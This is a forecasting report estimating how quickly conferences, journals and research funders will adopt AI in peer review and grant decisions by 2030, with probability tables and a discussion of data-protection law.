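Applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, compiled the figures and say it is not yet possible to pinpoint how much of the rise AI caused, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142% over the same period.

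Applications to the 12 funders had risen by 17% by 2024, or about 8% a year, according to a summary on the blog mundo1phone (2026). They then rose by about a third in the single year to 2025. If they had kept growing at 8% a year, they would have been up about 27% by 2025. That leaves roughly 30 of the 57 percentage points to be explained by AI and anything else that changed.

Budgets are one of those other things. Chemistry World reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants it awarded halved. At least three of those years came before ChatGPT. If a funder with a 30% success rate receives 80% more applications and awards as many grants as before, the rate falls to about 17%. If it also halves the number of awards, the rate falls to about 8%. The rise in applications and the fall in awards would therefore each have lowered the success rate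 by a similar factor. Fewer awards may not mean less money, though, because a funder may be making larger grants.

A shortage of grants can also increase applications, since rejected researchers often apply again. Conferences are a useful check because they have no grant budget to cut, and their submissions have grown even faster than applications to funders. But AI research was growing quickly anyway, so the growth at these conferences probably overstates AI's effect on submissions in other fields.

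Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, measured AI use in grant proposals. They studied about 5,700 confidential applications to NIH and the NSF from two large US universities, and 131,000 public award records, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). They had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, compared the wording with the originals, and used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract an LLM had altered. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one in which an LLM had altered roughly 10% to 15% of the text.

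Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than one at the 25th. There was no significant difference at NSF. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI text were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. The LLM's style does not seem to explain this, because rewriting the 2021 abstracts with an LLM barely changed their measured distinctiveness. These associations may not be causal, since researchers may use AI more often for safe, well-developed ideas.

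Since July 2025, NIH has not treated applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. If applicants believe AI improves their chances, a ban is unlikely to reduce the numbers much.

### Unpublished ideas

CAD needed only an image and a credit score only a payment record, but an LLM has to process the research idea itself, which a competitor could use. This is why NIH, the NSF and the ERC restrict what their reviewers may upload to AI tools.

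Confidentiality slows official use at levels 2 to 4, especially at funders. It matters less at machine learning conferences, where many authors post their papers online before review. A funder can avoid most of the problem by running a model on its own computers, but for now that means using a weaker model, as Yusuf's team did.

### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

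It is unclear whether refusing a grant counts as "similarly significant". The argument that it does is stronger for a fellowship that pays a researcher's salary than for a £50,000 grant towards a university's pilot project.

Having a person confirm the AI's decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when it refused a loan. By the same reasoning, if a programme officer nearly always follows an AI merit score, a level 4 system might legally count as level 5.

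The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. These rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. A British funder could therefore probably reject applications automatically, provided it had people to review any rejection an applicant challenged. If many applicants did so, the funder would save little time.

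Public bodies may also have to explain their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies, including the ERC, to give reasons for them. English law has no such general duty. In a case reported in 1994, a court ruled that the university funding council did not have to explain the low research rating it had given the Institute of Dental Surgery, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. A funder could hardly use that argument if AI had judged the application instead of an academic.

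An LLM can write a fluent explanation for any score, but Yuan and colleagues found that models' verdicts did not consistently follow from their own comments. Goldberg's rule for diagnosing patients was much easier to explain, since anyone could check its answer by doing the arithmetic on the five scales.

These rules slow adoption a lot at level 5 and less at level 4. They barely affect reviewers' private use of AI, because it leaves no official score to challenge. The evidence comes from the legal texts and from rulings on credit, so the rules' effect on research grants is still a guess. CRANE promised to reassess its applicants after a public outcry, not a court ruling.

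### Applicants who adapt, and applicants who object

A grant applicant can ask an LLM to score a draft, revise it and repeat until the score stops rising, whereas students taking the GMAT could not test drafts on e-rater during the exam. Applicants may also weaken a screen without trying to game it. A model trained on past winners, like the one at "la Caixa", favours proposals that resemble them, and Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI text already resemble past winners.

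A cautious screen also saves work only if there are weak proposals to remove. Times Higher Education reports that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Part of the change came before ChatGPT, and reviewers may also have become more generous. But if only one proposal in 20 is clearly too weak, removing those saves very little work, and a funder that wants to cut its workload substantially has to screen out competent proposals too, as CRANE did. This makes a safe version of level 4 less useful than it would have been in 2018.

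Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders put less weight on the proposal and more on the applicant and team, using AI to compare researchers' records and produce a shortlist. This would make it harder to win funding with polished prose. It would also mean profiling individuals, and data protection law applies much more directly to that than to scoring a text.

Another drawback, which Trattner and LaRosa (2026) point out in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, is that a researcher's record partly reflects earlier funding. In a Dutch study they cite, early-career applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost.

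The people judged by earlier aids, such as mammography patients and mortgage applicants, had little say in whether institutions adopted the software. Researchers are both the judged and the judges, and they run the conferences and advise the funders. For 29% of papers at ICML 2026, researchers insisted on reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. This distrust slows levels 3 to 5 but restrains level 2 less, because authors rarely find out how a reviewer wrote a report.

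### Do institutions set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, however quickly the technology improves. Invention can be fast, they say, but it takes time to turn inventions into products, persuade people to use them and reorganise work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it.

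Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes can do serious harm. They found that most of about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes still used decades-old statistics. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Grant applicants do not have to wait either, which helps explain why they got ahead of funders in using it.

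The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that they look at the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. LLMs are so general that people can fit them into their work much as they would consult an assistant.

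In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys count trivial uses along with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The reply fits peer review well at level 2, because each reviewer's rating counts towards the decision whether or not the conference approves of how the reviewer arrived at that rating. It is less convincing at levels 4 and 5. A funder that screens with AI affects only its own applicants, and no rival could replace a national funder by deciding faster. Journals do compete for authors, so they might feel more pressure to match a competitor that used AI to make quick decisions.

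The two sides also disagree about how far past cases can guide a forecast. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, possibly before 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens, though they expect the limits outside the technology to remain. A funder's duties to applicants are one such limit, and a more accurate model would not remove them.

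## How fast is AI likely to enter each kind of decision by 2030?

By the end of 2030, most researchers who review papers will probably use an LLM for part of the work, and at least three of the six largest AI conferences will probably show an official AI review to the people who decide. There is a slightly better than even chance that a large public funder will be using AI to screen applications and having people check the results. Rejection by AI alone will probably continue only at small organisations.

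These probabilities, and all those below, are this reference's own estimates. Each starts from a yearly rate in the closest past cases, adjusted for the ways AI differs from them. The true rate is uncertain, so the calculations for levels 3 and 4 use a low, a middle and a high rate, weighted by judgement at 30%, 50% and 20%.

### Level 1: administrative support

Plagiarism screening is the closest past case. Publishers responsible for about two-thirds of registered works adopted it in nine years, or roughly 12% of the remaining share each year. LLMs have since created new things to check. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR used software to look for references to nonexistent papers. The software raised many false alarms, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it. ICLR rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, for these and other violations.

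All six conferences and the three big publishers named earlier will very likely (about 95%) run AI checks of this kind in 2030. Public funders are further behind. If three of the ten largest already use text-matching software to propose reviewers, and 12% of the rest adopt it each year, about six will use it by 2030, and the chance of at least five is about 75%. The chance that at least half of the 50 largest private foundations will use it is about 50%, since a foundation with 100 applicants can match them to reviewers by hand.

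### Level 2: reviewers' own use

The ranges in this table have about an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

| Reviewers for | Latest figure for LLM use | Estimate for 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conferences | 50.5% (ICML 2026) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Journals | About a third (physical sciences, 2025) | 70% | 50–85% |
| Public funders | None | 50% | 25–75% |
| Private foundations | None | 55% | 30–80% |

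The journal estimate is based on a survey by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher. Among American adults, the odds of using generative AI have grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that pace, the share of reviewers using AI would rise from a third in 2025 to 79% in 2030. The journal estimate is lower than that because the survey counted any use in reviewing, and many uses were minor. The most common was polishing a finished review, with 73 mentions, while only six respondents had uploaded a whole article and asked for a report.

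The same calculation gives 53% for 2027. For the earlier question, I therefore estimate a 45% chance that a survey published in 2028 will find more than half of researchers reporting that they used an LLM in their latest review.

Official permission will lag behind use. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of a report they have written, but not share the manuscript with an AI tool, according to Panda's *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (2026). The quantum information conference QIP has a more liberal *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, which lets reviewers rely on AI analysis that they have verified and disclosed. Bans don't stop everyone, even in senior roles. ICML told its area chairs not to use generative AI in any form, yet 47% of those who answered its survey had used an LLM. Kim and colleagues say the chairs had no specific guidance, so many may have missed the rule.

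There is about a 35% chance that, by the end of 2028, at least two of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR will let reviewers ask an LLM for a paper's weaknesses. ICML has loosened its rules, but ICLR has tightened its own.

### Level 3: official AI text shown to human deciders

The six conferences are AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, CVPR and ACL. AAAI's pilot is the only known start in 11 conference-years since 2025, which gives a yearly rate of 9%. Two things justify a higher middle rate of 20%. Reviewer matching, an earlier change that organisers could make themselves, reached most AI conferences in three years. Workloads are also growing fast. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, more than all its earlier meetings combined, according to a post by Hiemstra (2026). Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that the latest ACL cycle drew over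 17,000 submissions, up from about 10,000 in the previous cycle.

AAAI is continuing its AI review pilot for the 2027 meeting. According to AAAI, reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own, and an AI summary of the reviewers' discussion now goes to the senior committee member who recommends a decision. That summary may influence the decision more than the AI review does, because a busy committee member receives it when deciding what to recommend.

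Growth in submissions does not have to lead to AI reviewing, however. AAAI also limits each author to ten submissions, and Hiemstra, who calls AI reviewing "completely insane", would rather have conferences invite their speakers.

| Organisations | Milestone for the end of 2030 | Yearly rates | Chance at each rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Three of the six attach an official AI review to most papers in full review | 9%, 20%, 35% | 50%, 91%, over 99% | 70% |
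| Journals | Elsevier, Springer Nature or Taylor & Francis routinely gives editors an AI report on the science at 100 or more journals | 5%, 12%, 20% | 46%, 78%, 93% | 60% |
| Public funders | Five of the ten largest let reviewers or panels work from AI summaries in an open call | 3%, 10%, 20% | Under 1%, 24%, 82% | 30% |
| Private foundations | A third of the 50 largest do the same | 2.5%, 12%, 25% | Under 1%, 84%, over 99% | 60% |

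The conference estimate is below the weighted average of 80% because a scandal could deter all the organisers at once, and AAAI could end its pilot. The stricter question, which has an earlier deadline, is whether NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR will attach an AI review to every paper in full review by the end of 2028. Six editions remain before then, and a 9% chance per edition gives a 43% chance overall. The estimate is slightly lower, at 40%, because few ICML respondents wanted an AI review for every submission.

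For journals, the middle rate is the rate at which they adopted plagiarism screening, because an AI report, like a plagiarism check, leaves the editor's powers unchanged. *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, already combines human and AI review to judge selected papers within seven days, according to the newsletter Scalene. Authors pressed for time may like that speed. The requirement of 100 journals lowers the estimate, because a publisher can run a fast track at one journal for years without extending it to others.

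For public funders, the low rate is 3%, the top of the 1% to 3% range found for past reforms of their decision rules. The middle rate is higher because an AI summary leaves the vote to the panel, but the ERC would have to change its rule against delegation before its reviewers could use one. The result depends heavily on the rate because five separate institutions must make the change to reach the milestone. A foundation needs only its own board's decision, and the low rate for foundations is the rate for grant lotteries.

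### Level 4: AI triage with a human check

One milestone would be for at least one of the ten largest public research funders to be using AI merit scores, with a human check, on 31 December 2030 to help choose which applications in its regular open calls get full review.

The starting rate is again 1% to 3% a year for each funder. Rising applications, the staff time that could be saved and pressure for faster decisions push it up. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that UKRI wants to decide on applicant-led bids within 90 days, half the present time. Confidentiality, data protection law and applicants' objections push the rate down, as does the small number of applications that a cautious screen removes. The low rate is 1%, if the factors slowing adoption prevail. The middle rate is 3%, if the factors favouring it slightly outweigh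 them. The high rate is 8%, if one funder's success persuades others.

At 3% a year, the chance that a particular funder starts within four years is 1 − 0.97^4, or 11%. Across ten funders, or 40 funder-years, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.97^40, or 70%.

Some funders that adopt AI triage will later stop using it. If each has a 20% chance of withdrawing it each year, the formula with reversals gives a chance of 3/23 × (1 − 0.77^4), or 8.5%, that a given funder is using it at the end of 2030. The chance that at least one of ten funders is using it then is 59%.

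A public reversal would slow adoption more than a quiet withdrawal. Suppose one of the ten funders starts in 2027, drops the system that year after an outcry like the one at CRANE, and does not try again. Suppose also that this cuts each of the other nine funders' chance of starting from 3% to 1% a year. The chance that any of them starts between 2028 and 2030 would then be 24%. If no funder had started in 2027, the chance of a start in the same three years would have been 60%.

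| Yearly rate | One named funder starts | At least one of ten starts | At least one of ten in use at the end of 2030 | Another funder starts after a public reversal in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 33% | 26% | 9% |
| 3% | 11% | 70% | 59% | 24% |
| 8% | 28% | 96% | 90% | 52% |

The weighted average probability that a system will be in use at the end of 2030 is 55%. A public reversal in 2027 would lower the estimate to about 25%, based on a guess that other funders would become a third as likely to start using one. Institutions sometimes go ahead despite a neighbour's reversal, as England did when it issued adjusted exam grades two days after Scotland withdrew its own.

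The earlier question about NIH, UKRI and the German Research Foundation is easier to satisfy in one way, because a single funding call counts even if the funder then stops, but only those three funders qualify. The weighted average is 31%, and UKRI's planned trial raises the estimate to 35%.

The same method, with the same 20% chance of withdrawal, gives these figures for the other organisations.

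| Organisations | Milestone, in use at the end of 2030 | Yearly rates | Chance at each rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | One of the six uses AI merit scores to help reject papers before full review | 1%, 3%, 8% | 16%, 41%, 76% | 40% |
| Journals | One of the three publishers does so | 2%, 6%, 12% | 16%, 41%, 65% | 40% |
| Private foundations | Five of the 50 largest use AI merit scores to help select applications for rejection | 2.5%, 5%, 12% | 28%, 83%, over 99% | 70% |

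The forecast uses the same adoption rates for conferences as for funders. Conferences can change their rules each year, but the researchers who run them are the people the system would judge. For journals, the forecast uses half the rate at which they adopted plagiarism screening, because editors already reject many manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, and an AI score would fit easily into that step. Outsiders might never hear of it, since conferences rarely disclose automated screening, as Baumann and colleagues note, and publishers have even less reason to. There is about a 25% chance that a publisher starts using AI this way and says so publicly, as the earlier question required.

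The "la Caixa" Foundation's start gives a yearly rate of 2.6% for funders in general. Foundations face fewer public-law duties and often have small staffs, so their middle rate is double the lottery rate. The same two factors make this estimate the hardest to check.

### Level 5: decisions by AI alone

CRANE's triage is the only documented case at this level, and it did not last. One case is too little to estimate a rate for large institutions, so the following figures are mostly judgement. The chance of a standing practice by the end of 2030 is about 3% at any of the six conferences, 5% at the three publishers and 10% at the 50 largest foundations. The chance that a national funder decides even one grant on merit without a person reading the application is also about 10%, and this would most likely involve very small awards.

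AI-only rejection as a standing practice *anywhere* is much more likely, because so many bodies could try it. If 1,000 small journals, networks and charities each had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting in a given year, about four would start by 2030. If half gave up and half of the rest never disclosed the practice, one documented case would remain on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The estimate is 65%. Whether the first such body continues the practice may depend more on how much work its applicants put into applying than on how accurate its model is.

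### What others have forecast

There seems to be no published forecast that gives a probability or date for journals or funders adopting AI. The closest question on a forecasting platform was Pfau's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, which had 132 traders on Manifold. During 2025 the price implied a 70% to 73% chance. The question was about quality and was to be resolved on the opinion of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, so it is weak evidence of what institutions would do.

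In mid-2026, SciPinion, a company that polls scientific experts, asked whether AI would perform parts of expert review at the level of a credentialed expert within five years. Of the 64 respondents who explained their answers, 38 expected it to do some parts, 13 expected it to do most of the review, and 12 said no. Many of the 38 wanted a human to sign off. The 165 respondents who didn't explain their answers may have different views. Even if AI becomes able to do this work, it may not be authorised to do it.

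In 2025, 41% of physical scientists surveyed by IOP Publishing expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review, up from 29% in 2024, though the second sample was smaller and drawn from a different population. But 57% would be unhappy if AI wrote a review of their own manuscript, according to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*. This gap between optimism about AI in peer review and willingness to be reviewed by it supports a higher estimate for level 3 than for level 4.

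Individual experts mostly predict that AI will help more without fully replacing people, and Spichak sums up researchers' expectations the same way in a medical journal's news section. One editor quoted in Editage's *Peer Review in 2030* expects editorial checks to be mainly automated by then, which matches the level 1 estimate. Kohane goes further in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, saying that AI reviewing at journals is "going to accelerate rapidly". A rate of 20% a year for level 3 would fit that view and raise the journal estimate by perhaps 15 points.

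The strongest case for faster adoption is a forecast of reviewer workload. In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Hahnel projects that demand for reviewers will soon exceed supply, based on Elsevier's submissions, which grew by about 17% in a year, twice the historical rate for published papers. At that rate, submissions in 2030 would be about 2.2 times those of 2025. But one year at one publisher is a thin basis for the projection, and journals can also reduce demand by charging for submissions or limiting them.

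### Signals that should change the estimates

| Signal | When | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI keeps or drops AI reviews for its 2028 meeting | Probably by mid-2027 | Three conferences with official AI reviews: 70% to 80% if kept, 50% if dropped |
| Results of the NeurIPS 2026 experiment | No date, probably 2027 | The same milestone: up to 80% if chairs clearly prefer the LLM-assisted reviews |
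| NIH or the ERC lets reviewers use AI summaries on a secure system | No date | AI summaries at five large funders: 30% to 45% |
| ARPA-H extends its LLM notes beyond the IGoR programme | No date | The same milestone: 30% to 35% |
| UKRI's retrospective trial leads to AI triage of live applications | By the end of 2028 | AI triage at a large public funder: 55% to 80% |
| UKRI drops the idea after the trial | Any time | The same milestone: 55% to 45% |
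| A large funder publicly reverses its AI triage | Any time | The same milestone: 55% to about 25% |

UKRI has until 2031 to halve its processing times, so if it is behind schedule, it would feel the most pressure to automate in 2029 and 2030. If quotas and staff triage have shortened the queue by then, UKRI may not need AI, so meeting its target early would be mild evidence against AI triage. NIH is more likely than the ERC to revise its rules first, because its rules date from 2023, when few reviewers had access to a secure LLM, while the ERC issued its rules only in March 2026.

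The next ICLR figures should help show how reviewers themselves are using LLMs. The conference published its 2026 retrospective at the end of March, so one for 2027 may appear in spring 2027, and the reviews for 2028 should become public around November 2027. If GigaCheck, one of the two detectors that Gusev ran, still flags about 17% of reviews while the other, MELD, flags a growing share, reviewers are still using LLMs mainly to help with their own reviews. If GigaCheck's share passes 25%, more reviewers are having LLMs write the whole review, and organisers will have a stronger reason to replace hidden AI reviews with labelled ones.

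Journal policies are also changing. PLOS Medicine (2026) announced changes to its AI rules on 2 December. If a large publisher let reviewers upload manuscripts to its own secure tool, that would remove the main obstacle in Elsevier's current policy, and the 2030 estimate for journal reviewers would rise from 70% to about 80%.
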